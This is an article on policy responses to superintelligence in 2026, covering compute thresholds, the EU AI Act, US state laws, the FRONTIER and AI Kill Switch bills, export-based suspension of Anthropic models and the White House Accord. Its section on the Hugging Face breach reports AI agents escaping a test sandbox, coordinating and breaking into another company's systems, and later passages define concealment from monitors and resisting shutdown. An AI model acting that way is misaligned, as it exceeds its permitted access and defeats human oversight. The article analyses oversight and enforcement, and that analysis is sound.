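# Regulation, warnings and international enforcement as responses to superintelligence

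## What could be stopped, by whom, and at what point

Superintelligence is an AI system that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all cognitive tasks. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined the word in roughly this way in a 2014 book. No such system exists, but several companies are openly working towards one. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, has put the chance that AI's future goes very badly at one in four. Legislators in Britain and the United States introduced bills to ban superintelligence in September 2026, but no government has enacted such a ban.

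If a developer (the company or state body that trains an advanced model) will not or cannot stop by itself, others can respond in three ways. A state can pass rules and bans, governments can warn developers or one another, and states can agree on limits and back them with inspection, sanctions and, in extreme cases, force. All three require someone who can act while it would still help, and there are fewer opportunities to do so than talk of "stopping AI" suggests.

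### One term, two meanings

Companies today sell frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. These models solve long problems on their own and write much of the code their makers use to build the next ones. Opinions differ on how far they are from superintelligence, and the distance depends on the definition. Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* calls them nowhere near it. Bostrom required a wide margin over humans in virtually every field, while AP uses the word for any model that exceeds human-level intelligence, a much lower standard.

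Official American terminology adds a second confusion. On September 29, 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" or "SI". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presented the change as the start of an era. The order defines SI as whatever federal law already calls artificial intelligence, according to the passage quoted in Business Today's *'AI is like fake news': Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence'*. The U.S. Code's *15 U.S.C. § 9401 (Definitions)* applies that term to any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards objectives that humans have set, which includes spam filters. The president's science adviser had 60 days, until November 28, to propose a new legal definition, as MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'*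 reported.

ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) printed both governments' accounts of an agreement they had reached that month. The agreement set up what the American text calls a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese text calls an "AI Dialogue". The two governments had agreed to talk about AI in general, and neither text commits anyone to anything about superintelligence in Bostrom's sense.

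### What a rule can measure

No instrument measures superintelligence, so lawmakers who want to forbid it have to forbid something else that can be counted or tested. The usual candidate is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). The developer's program uses these operations to process vast quantities of text and other data and to adjust the model's weights, which are billions of numbers, a little at a time.

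A threshold is the measured level at which a legal duty or prohibition begins. According to Landes in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, the ban that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed in the US Congress sets a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations, above which development would pause until a federal review process is running. A single chip performing 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second without a break would take about 317 years to reach that total, while ten thousand such chips would take less than twelve days. Proposals for control often mention chips because nobody can exceed such a threshold quickly without a great many of them.

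A large advantage of regulating by compute is that developers can estimate it before training begins. But compute is only a proxy for a model's abilities. As methods improve, developers can achieve the same abilities with fewer operations, so a fixed compute threshold will miss models it was meant to cover.

The alternative is to test what a model can do. President Trump adopted this approach in June 2026 with Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under the resulting voluntary framework, the National Security Agency uses a secret benchmark to decide which models count as frontier models, according to heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*. Developers may ask in advance whether a model still in development is likely to qualify. Asking early is useful because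 a capability test can give a firm answer only once the model exists.

Some legislators focus instead on what a model is used for, especially recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do the next round. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) describes a reworked US House bill, the FRONTIER Act, that would add disclosure and audit requirements for such work. If each round takes less time than the last, a regulator who needs a year to respond may face a system several generations newer than the one that first caused concern. The process can also run entirely inside one company, without any customers.

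### From the chip to the user

The earliest chance to intervene is in the supply of chips. A government that controls exports can refuse a licence, a manufacturer can refuse to ship, and either can reverse its decision until the chips are delivered. Lau and colleagues report that the US Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 11, 2026, but none had shipped as of that month. Nvidia says it has since halted shipments to China of the H200, its chip at the centre of the dispute. After delivery, the exporter has little control, because the buyer can resell the chips or use them for something else. Access to rented chips is easier to withdraw, because the data centre's owner can cut a customer off. In November 2026, the Commerce Department moved against a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent restricted chips abroad. However, chip controls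 hold back harmless projects as well as dangerous ones.

Once training has begun, the developer or the data centre operator can stop it at any time. The state where the machines are located can too, if its law gives it the power and its officials know about the run. Stopping at this stage destroys little that matters to anyone but the owner, since the half-trained weights are a file that can be deleted and the researchers keep what they have learned. Stopping becomes harder after training ends, because the most expensive step is over and running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training it.

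Most developers use a new model internally before announcing it. During this stage, called internal deployment, only the developer's staff are sure to know about the model, so a government can intervene only if the law requires the company to report it or an employee discloses it. Recursive self-improvement would happen at this stage, which is why some proposals would require a waiting period before a new model may help improve its successors. Deleting a model would not undo any help it had already given. Theft is also a risk at this stage, because the developer cannot regain control of the weights once someone has copied them.

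A developer that offers a model as a service keeps the weights on computers it controls, and customers send in requests. The developer can therefore tighten the safeguards overnight or withdraw the model, and a government can order it to do so. Backers of a "kill switch", such as the one in the proposed AI Kill Switch Act in the United States, rely on this control. Withdrawal does not repair harm that users have already done or recover the answers that rival developers have collected to train their own models.

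Publishing a model's weights is the clearest irreversible step in the whole sequence. Anyone can then download them, run them on private machines, pass them on, and remove the built-in refusals with some further training. A hosting site can delete its copy and a court can fine the publisher, but neither can reach the copies that strangers hold. After publication, only those who deal with the model's use can still reduce the damage: cloud companies that turn away customers, police who pursue offenders, and engineers who repair the flaws that a model might exploit.

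Evidence that a model is dangerous grows as the options for stopping or undoing it shrink. Almost every option is open before training, but nobody can show at that point that the planned model would be dangerous. There may be plenty of proof after release, when little can be done about it.

### The breach at Hugging Face

In July 2026, an unreleased AI system broke into another company. Much of the debate, however, focuses on testing models before public release and withholding those that fail.

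OpenAI was running models through ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. The models ran as agents, able to use tools and pursue a task over many steps, in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to have no open route to the internet. Some safeguards were off so that the results would reflect the models' full ability. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents got onto the internet on July 8 through an unknown flaw in an internal software store. They found login credentials that users had left exposed, and between July 11 and 13 they broke into parts of Hugging Face, which hosts models and data for other developers, and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI calls this an unintended byproduct of the agents' attempts to solve the test.

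Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that roughly 1,200 agents had found a way to communicate and about 700 joined the attack. The three researchers, from the evaluation group METR and Redwood Research, worked at OpenAI for six days. OpenAI could redact their text, but they state that, apart from the redactions they flag, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

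OpenAI's first account, reported in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), named GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, and a more capable model that OpenAI described as pre-release. According to the August report, the second model was an internal research prototype, not intended for release, and it carried out most of the breach. This correction matters to lawmakers because a rule requiring approval before release would eventually have covered a pre-release model, but never this prototype.

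People at OpenAI could have stopped the run, and had several occasions to do so. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) made this the main point of its coverage, and OpenAI's own chronology bears it out:

- In late May an internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission.
- On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call advised that the test did not have to stop.
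- On July 5, after the agents' activity had knocked out the software store, OpenAI took it offline. It resumed cyber tests on July 7, and the escape came the next day.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, attributed the intrusion to an autonomous AI system, and the company reported it to law enforcement without knowing whose system it was. OpenAI did not connect the attack with its own tests until July 20. It told the public on July 21, five days after Hugging Face had, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted. OpenAI stopped all training and use of the prototype on July 25.

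One company could therefore have stopped the agents at any time, but it did not recognize the problem. A government with full authority to halt the tests would have had no information to act on before July 16, and for four more days it would not have known where to send the order. A duty to report incidents might have alerted the government sooner, but only if staff had thought the June alert worth reporting, and they had not considered it serious enough to interrupt a test.

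The case supports only limited conclusions. OpenAI maintains that the guardrails on its commercial products would have flagged the behaviour as unsafe, and Hugging Face found no sign that anyone had tampered with the public models it hosts. The prototype was not a superintelligence, and because it ran on OpenAI's machines, OpenAI could shut it down and restrict access to the weights. Still, preventing release is too narrow an aim if an unreleased model can act on the world. Capability thresholds also carry a risk, because somebody has to run a model, often with safeguards off, to find out whether it has crossed one. In July, such testing led to the harm.

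### When a measure is a last resort

A last resort is a measure justified only when milder ones have failed or would come too late. This condition is necessary but not sufficient. An air strike that had no chance of working, or that would do more harm than it prevented, would be unjustified even if everything milder had failed. A last resort may also be the first step anyone takes, if every milder step would come too late.

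The possible measures run roughly from mildest to most severe. Standing rules bind every developer before anyone has identified a dangerous project. Next come warnings, in which a regulator or a foreign government names the system that worries it and says what will follow. A stop order then compels a particular developer to halt a run or withdraw a model. Developers who defy the order, or states that shelter them, can face sanctions, then sabotage (the threat on which the proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, relies), and finally armed force. The later measures are also harder to reverse, since a regulator can quickly lift a mistaken stop order but nobody can undo a mistaken strike on a data centre.

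Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy published an early survey of proposed responses in 2014. They sorted the proposals by kind rather than severity: what society could do, including regulating the technology or abandoning it outright; how people could constrain a system from outside; and how designers could make it safe from within. Much of the later debate about halting development falls into the first category.

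How often the condition "would come too late" applies depends on who is right about first attempts. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that engineers normally learn from their failures but could not do so with superintelligence. They say a system able to overpower its makers would prevent them from correcting it, so the first attempt at that level has to succeed, and tests on weaker systems cannot settle whether it will. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, accepts that there may be a first critical attempt but thinks earlier failures can teach developers something about it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists who regard AI as a normal technology, expect its effects to spread slowly enough for institutions to adjust, and so do not expect any single attempt to be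 decisive.

Both camps can find some support in July's events. OpenAI survived a failure, studied it and changed its safeguards, as the sceptics would expect, but it had also spent weeks treating the alarms as routine. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, nobody will be able to try a milder measure against a superintelligence, see it fail and then try a harsher one. The case for drastic action would have to rest entirely on a forecast that anything milder would come too late, and the developer or state facing that action would have strong reasons to dispute the forecast.

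## National laws that can hold back or withdraw a model

Most laws on frontier models do not let a regulator order a developer to withhold or withdraw a model. They require developers to publish safety plans and report accidents, but leave that decision to the company. The European Union's AI Act is an exception. In the United States, two bills before Congress would create a power to stop a model. Neither was law in June 2026, so the federal government used export law to force two frontier models off the market.

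| Instrument | Threshold | Main duties | Highest civil penalty | Can an authority stop a model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (in force) | 10<sup>25</sup> operations, as a presumption | Assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes, once the model is on the EU market |
| California, SB 53 (in force) | 10<sup>26</sup> operations; most duties begin above $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation | No |
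| New York, RAISE Act (from January 1, 2027) | As in California | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | No |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | 10<sup>26</sup> operations, with further tiers by revenue and spending | Safety framework, audits, incident reports | $10 million per violation per day for defying an emergency order | Yes, including during training and internal use |
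| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Over $100 million in computing and at least $500 million in yearly revenue | Keep the means to shut the system down, report incidents within 15 days | $20 million a day for defying an emergency order | Yes, after a covered incident |
| White House Accord (voluntary) | None; six companies signed | None that bind | None | No |

### Recall in Europe, reports in the American states

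The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" once its training has taken more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, though the developer can contest this. The European Commission can also give a model trained with less computation the same classification because of its abilities, for instance after an alert from its scientific panel. The developer of such a model must test it, reduce the risks the tests reveal, protect the weights and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office.

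Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and then request that the developer restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Act's term is "request", but a developer that ignores one risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum fine would be €1.5 billion, a large sum but perhaps less than a leading model earns.

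The Act's duties also apply only after a developer has placed a model on the EU market. The Act exempts research, testing and development before that point. The Commission can therefore withdraw a model from the EU market but cannot halt a training run in California. It probably could not have acted against the prototype that broke into Hugging Face, because OpenAI never meant to sell it.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies above a compute threshold ten times the European one. Developers above its revenue threshold must publish how they assess catastrophic risks and send summaries of the risks from their internal use of models to the state. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The state's attorney general can sue a developer that breaks these rules, but the law doesn't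 let any official order a model off the market.

New York came closer to such a power. The RAISE Act, as its legislature passed it in June 2025, would have forbidden large developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December in exchange for amendments that removed this prohibition and brought the law close to California's. The law now requires developers to publish and report information, and an office in the state's Department of Financial Services oversees them.

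The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the FRONTIER Act, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, lists Illinois' SB 315 with the California and New York statutes as a closely related law on frontier safety.

Reporting laws can help stop a model by alerting an authority that has the power to act, and a published safety plan gives prosecutors something to hold a company to. But if a report goes to a state office that cannot act on it, only the company or another authority can stop the model.

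### The FRONTIER Act and the states

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on July 23, 2026. The bill would place more duties on larger developers. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations would have to publish a report on it and tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents. Developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years and have more than $50 million in revenue would also need a published safety framework and a yearly audit. Once a developer reached $10 billion in spending and $5 billion in revenue, it would have to retain an independent verification organization, a licensed outside body that could access the developer's records at any time. If that body concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the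 matter to the Secretary of Commerce.

The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. This power is much broader than the EU's because it covers models that have never reached a customer. But the threshold is high, since a catastrophic risk means a risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction or a cyberweapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without supervision, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

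The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, sets out two stages for suspending a model. The Secretary can first issue a provisional order based on a preliminary determination, and it takes effect as soon as the developer receives it. The developer normally gets a warning and a chance to fix the problem beforehand, but the Secretary can skip this step if the danger leaves no time for it. A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. To keep the model suspended, the Secretary must make a written finding and issue a final order before the provisional one expires. A final order lasts 90 days, and each renewal requires a new finding based on the facts at that time.

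These deadlines are also tight for the government. A developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary has thirty days from receiving the application to decide. If both use all their time, five days remain to issue the final order.

An order would also cover fine-tuned copies of the model and, unless the Secretary chose otherwise, later models trained in substantial part on its outputs. Anyone who wilfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years. The Commerce Department could raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them. This is a weakness because, as training methods improve, dangerous models could take fewer operations to train and fall below the thresholds, and only Congress could extend the Secretary's power to cover them.

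Most of the public dispute concerns a different clause, which, as introduced, would forbid states to impose "new substantive obligations" on developers for disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reports. Trahan's office named SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the clause's targets. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office (2026) defended it as a way to prevent a patchwork of standards. State rules do differ. For example, a developer may have 15 days to report an incident to California and 72 hours to report the same incident to New York.

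Critics of the clause want federal law to set a minimum that states may exceed. Neither California's law nor New York's allows anyone to stop a model, so displacing them would not remove any public power to do so. Those states would lose their own reports, although their attorneys general could opt in to receive the federal ones. States would also have less room to experiment, because the clause would prevent them from requiring an outside body's approval to train or release a model. A state therefore could not revive New York's original idea through a licensing scheme.

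Trahan has since moved towards the critics. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that her reworked version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, and that Obernolte had not signed on. Her summary of the new version came out on November 19, but no bill text had followed a week later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

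### The AI Kill Switch Act, step by step

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a narrower bill on the same day in July. Their proposal (H.R. 9917) would put the Department of Homeland Security in charge and would require companies to be able to shut down their systems before anyone orders them to. Under the text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the procedure would run as follows:

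1. Coverage depends on two tests. The computing power used to develop the system must cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. The company must offer such a system to others, through a hosted service or something similar, and must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year.
2. Within 90 days of enactment, the department would issue rules that require these companies to keep the technical means to stop a system from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut it down.
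3. A company that learns of a "covered incident" would have 15 days to report it.
4. If the Secretary of Homeland Security determined that such an incident had occurred, he or she could order a proportionate response, up to a complete shutdown, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence.
5. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and records, warn users and confirm that it had complied. The department would then check, on site if necessary.
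6. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, and the department would have five days to answer, with silence counting as a refusal. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. A request for reconsideration would not suspend the order.
7. Ordinary violations would cost up to $2 million a day, and violations of the emergency provisions up to $20 million a day.

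*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, describes an emergency power to order a slowdown or shutdown. The bill also asks the department to consider a graduated scheme for the capability that companies keep in place, with measures such as limiting how fast a system answers, disabling one ability, or moving users back to an earlier version. The last option matters where a hospital or power company relies on the model, because the department must also weigh the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure.

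The effect of the penalties depends on the company's revenue. For a company that only just meets the revenue test, fines for 25 days of noncompliance could equal everything it earned from the system in a year. A developer with $50 billion in yearly revenue takes in about $137 million a day and could pay the maximum fine out of that for a long time, so the department would need to refer the case to the Attorney General for a court order.

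A covered incident can take four forms: interference with a lawful shutdown instruction; unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million in economic damage; a system's concealment of its abilities or actions from those monitoring it; and loss of control, in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Only the second requires measurable harm. The Secretary of Homeland Security could not act until one of the four had happened, whereas the Secretary of Commerce could act on a forecast under the FRONTIER Act. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that the first failure of a superintelligence would be the last, an order issued after the failure would be useless. For the weaker systems that exist now, requiring an incident first has the advantage that officials cannot use the power on a hunch.

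#### Would it have covered the Hugging Face breach?

Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI took responsibility for the breach, which makes the breach an obvious test of the bill. Broadband Breakfast pointed out that the bill might fail this test on two counts.

The first difficulty is that the bill excludes tests. An event counts as a covered incident only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking a test of hacking ability when they broke out. OpenAI could argue that the whole episode was part of a structured test. The department could answer that the test ended when the agents left the sandbox. The bill's wording gives that answer some support, because it defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and Hugging Face's servers were not part of OpenAI's. But the bill does not define "other structured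 testing", and a company's lawyers would surely use that omission.

The second difficulty is that the more capable of the two models was an internal prototype. Broadband Breakfast reads the bill as covering only systems that a company offers to third parties. But the bill makes offering a system to others part of the definition of a covered company, and defines a covered system as one that took more than $100 million of computing to develop. If OpenAI qualified as a covered company because of the models it sells, its prototype might therefore count as a covered system. A court could accept either reading, and Congress could settle both points in a sentence or two.

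Even on the generous reading, an order would have come late. OpenAI traced the attack to its own tests on July 20, so it would have had until August 4 to report to the department, and by then it had stopped all use of the prototype. The standing duty to have a working shutdown procedure would not have helped much either, because OpenAI had the means to stop the agents.

The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, counts loss of control of a model as a reportable incident even if it causes no harm, and its emergency power covers internal use. But to use that power in this case, the Secretary would have had to find an imminent risk of mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage, and the theft of four code repositories is weak evidence of such a risk.

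### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government stopped two models without either bill. A Commerce Department letter that Anthropic received on June 12 barred the company from giving any foreign national access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the ban applied inside the United States as well as abroad, and covered the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone and kept its older models running.

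Two features of American export law allowed the department to move this fast. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The department can also impose a licence requirement at once by sending a company an "is informed" letter, without writing a new regulation and going through the public consultation this normally involves. Lawfare considered this legal framework plausible, at least on its face. Just Security pointed out that the government had not published the order, the reasons for it or its legal basis.

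The two provisions that the department cited were a poor fit for the order, according to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog. The first concerns military-intelligence uses by users from certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but the order covered foreign nationals in general and the letter identified no such use. The second allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. Anthropic complied, although the essay found that the company had a plausible defence because the export rules exempt widely disseminated software.

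Anthropic believed officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way of phrasing requests that gets around a model's safeguards. It said the government offered only verbal evidence, and that the technique essentially meant asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The demonstration the company reviewed found a few minor, known vulnerabilities, which Anthropic said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without a jailbreak. These are a company's claims about its own product, and the government released nothing that outsiders could use to check them.

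Anthropic's broader objection is harder to dismiss. No developer can yet prevent every jailbreak, so the company argued that withdrawing a model whenever someone finds a narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all new releases across the industry. It said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

The department lifted the controls in two steps. In late June it let Anthropic restore some access to Mythos 5, according to a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reported by Fortune (2026). DW reported that the first users were a small group of American cybersecurity firms. On June 30, after 18 days, Lutnick withdrew the controls entirely, and both models were available again the next day. His statement, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export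 restrictions*, cited an evaluation of the models' current "diversion risks", meaning the risk that the technology would fall into the wrong hands. DW also described a letter, seen by Reuters, in which Lutnick tied the decision to promises by Anthropic, including one to detect and address security risks proactively. Whether the original jailbreak had been dangerous remained unsettled.

A government can remove a hosted model from worldwide use in a single evening if the developer is within its jurisdiction and obeys. The order was directed at foreigners but cut off Americans too. As Anthropic described it, however, the order did not stop the company's American staff from using the models to build the next ones. Tech Policy Press viewed the episode as stretching the export system to cover technology that it does not fit comfortably.

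The FRONTIER Act would narrow this route. Federal officials, including the president, could restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk only through the act's emergency orders, and a developer could ask a court to set aside any other measure taken on that ground. An administration could still try to avoid this limit by citing another reason, such as espionage.

### What the White House Accord commits its signatories to

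On September 29, three months after the administration took compulsory action against one company, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is a one-page set of promises that the administration had asked the companies to make. It calls for internal controls and outside auditors, and Trump described it as "morally binding".

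*Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a Homeland Security News Wire article by a former staff member of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, examines the pact's wording. The committee negotiates enforceable security agreements with companies. In the pact's central sentence, the signatories state that they "believe each company should implement" four layers of controls and audits. A company that implemented none of them would not violate this sentence, because it states only a belief about what companies should do. The companies use "will", which expresses a commitment, only at the end, where they undertake to meet regularly and establish standards and best practices.

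Even with firmer wording, the Accord would not have been enough, because it has the force of neither a law nor an executive order and does not change what the companies gain by pressing ahead. It might still be useful as a draft for legislation. If the six companies agree on common audit standards, Congress could later write them into law, and the signatories would find it awkward to call their own standards unworkable.

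### Expertise, courts and copies

Using an emergency power well depends on officials' judgement, and companies know far more about their models than officials do. Outsiders still cannot tell whether the government mistook a routine ability for a special danger in June, as Anthropic's account implies, or recognized a danger that the company had missed or played down. The problem may be getting worse. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute told AP that more powerful models are harder to oversee and that their reasons for acting are harder to understand.

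The usual reply is that a government can draw on outside expertise. The European Commission can appoint outside experts, and the FRONTIER Act would place a verification organization inside the largest developers before any emergency arises. If the Secretary of Commerce has published test methods, the Secretary would have to apply them before making a formal finding. But a provisional order could be issued without any technical assessment. This is deliberate, because a careful assessment may take too long in an emergency.

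Court review involves a similar trade-off. If judges paused every stop order until both sides had argued the case, a dangerous model could run for months, so both bills keep orders in force during a challenge. Under the FRONTIER Act, courts could review a provisional order only after a final one had followed, except on constitutional grounds. A mistaken order could therefore do its damage before a judge saw it. The June suspension lasted 18 days, well within the length of one provisional order. A hearing within 40 days does little for a company that is quickly losing customers, and a government that disliked a particular developer could exploit the delay. This concern is plausible in Anthropic's case, since earlier in 2026 the same administration had tried to label the company a "supply chain risk", a move that Lawfare called legally dubious.

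Supporters can answer that an order would at least have to come with stated reasons, a report to Congress within three days and conditions for ending it. The letter of June 12 gave Anthropic no specific details of the government's concern. A developer faces an official with broad export powers either way, so a statute with deadlines is an improvement.

Courts and experts cannot help once copies of a model are out of reach. An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would bind the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly acts with them, but not a stranger who had already downloaded open weights. The Kill Switch Act is written for a company that runs the model as a service and can switch it off. A developer that gives its weights away and earns little from them would not meet the Act's revenue test. Export law may have a similar gap. Its exemption for widely disseminated software,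 which Anthropic could have invoked for a service it still controlled, would more naturally cover weights that anyone can download.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could in principle suspend a planned release of open weights, but would need evidence of imminent catastrophe before many people outside the company had tested the model. American law can keep a foreign developer's model out of the American market and perhaps off American chips, but American inspectors cannot enter the developer's data centre.

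### Capture

Regulatory capture occurs when the companies that an agency is supposed to control shape its rules for their own benefit. Conditions in frontier AI favour capture because a handful of firms employ most of the people who understand the technology. On June 2, 2026, OpenAI published a blueprint for federal regulation. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) notes that the blueprint came a day after the White House's executive order on AI security, in the week when OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, met congressional leaders, and alongside the draft that developed into the FRONTIER Act. In early August the largest developers met officials at the White House to discuss the rules for frontier models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller laboratories were unhappy that these rules were not being made public.

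The thresholds in these laws largely address economists' usual worry that incumbents will welcome costly rules because small competitors cannot afford them. A start-up with $20 million in revenue has no obligations under the Kill Switch Act, and only companies that have spent $10 billion on AI would need a verification organization. If anything, the heaviest duties give challengers some room to grow because they apply only to larger companies.

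Capture can also make the rules too weak, which thresholds don't prevent. Under the FRONTIER Act, each of the largest developers would hire its own assessor, which gives the assessor a reason to keep its client happy. As safeguards, the assessor would need a licence, would have to show its independence from the industry, and could lose the licence if models it had verified proved unsafe. Congress's auditors would also report every year on whether assessors were independent in practice. But the bill would make assessors immune from lawsuits over catastrophes except for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury, so an assessor that was merely careless would face little risk of being sued by victims.

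The FRONTIER Act relies on the Commerce Department, whose dealings with the chip industry were under scrutiny in November 2026. Lau and colleagues recount a New York Times report that the department's agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a large Nvidia customer, for suspected chip smuggling, until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them and the case went to the Justice Department. The Commerce Department says it followed proper procedure, and it has since put Megaspeed on a trade blacklist. Even so, the affair gives legislators a reason to ask whether one politically appointed secretary should hold the emergency power alone.

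The risk of capture is a reason to design the law well rather than to have none. Without a law, companies would set all their own limits, and the Accord gives an idea of how strict those would be. The design should include published test methods, assessors that the developer does not choose, and more than one authority able to act. State laws that federal law does not displace would provide that last safeguard, which is a point in favour of Trahan's floor.

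### Prospects in the new Congress

The elections of November 3, 2026 gave Democrats at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats from January 2027. More than half of the voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centres had strongly influenced their vote. Several people with a record on AI gain influence. House Democrats have elected Lieu to chair their caucus, the party's fourth-highest House post. Scott Wiener, who wrote several of California's AI laws as a state legislator, has won a House seat. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists independently verified safety standards among his plans.

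Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, four more than the Democrats have. President Trump has resisted anything that might slow the AI industry, and overriding his veto would take two thirds of each chamber. If every member voted and every Democrat agreed, that would require about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. A law allowing the government to hold back or withdraw a model therefore needs either the president's consent or enough Republican votes to override him.

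Both bills have Republican sponsors, and Moran is one of three chairs of a new cross-party caucus on AI safety. But Obernolte's hesitation shows that this Republican support is fragile. The change that makes the FRONTIER Act acceptable to Democrats who want a federal floor also removes the single national standard, which its Republican author had offered as a main benefit. AP reported in early December that lawmakers still had not agreed on whether federal rules should override state rules. They also disagree about which committees should handle AI, and some incoming chairs have lobbied against a select panel that would take work from them.

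The Kill Switch Act avoids most of this dispute because it displaces no state safety laws. Lieu said in November that Congress could pass it before the session ends on January 3, but late that month it was still in the Homeland Security Committee. If it fails, he can reintroduce it in the next House, which his party will control. Broader measures, such as the proposed ban on superintelligence, would be harder to pass.

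The states may act sooner. Democrats will hold 30 governorships and have taken full control of six more state governments. Purser thinks Congress will reach a deal, partly because of the pressure from state laws. Companies that face a growing number of state regimes have a motive to accept a federal law, even one with a power to stop their models, if it gives them a single set of rules. A federal floor would give them less uniformity, so the concession that wins over Democrats may also lose the bill some industry support.

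## Legal speed limits, capability ceilings and bans

An order under the FRONTIER Act or the AI Kill Switch Act would stop one model after officials became alarmed about it. Legislators could instead set a limit in advance for every developer, and the proposals of autumn 2026 would do this in three ways. A speed limit would control how quickly each generation of models can help build the next. A capability ceiling would cap how capable models may become until developers show that their safeguards are good enough. A ban would forbid anyone from building superintelligence.

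The word "pacing" is often used for both speed limits and capability ceilings. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* uses it for controlling when developers in a given jurisdiction reach a specified level of capability, in effect a temporary ceiling. Dario Amodei of Anthropic uses it for slowing progress enough that safety work can keep up. A developer could obey one kind of limit and still defeat the purpose of the other. A company that must wait 90 days between model generations can still reach superintelligence, only later, while a company subject only to a ceiling can race to the permitted maximum before finishing its safety research.

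### Amodei's argument for slowing down

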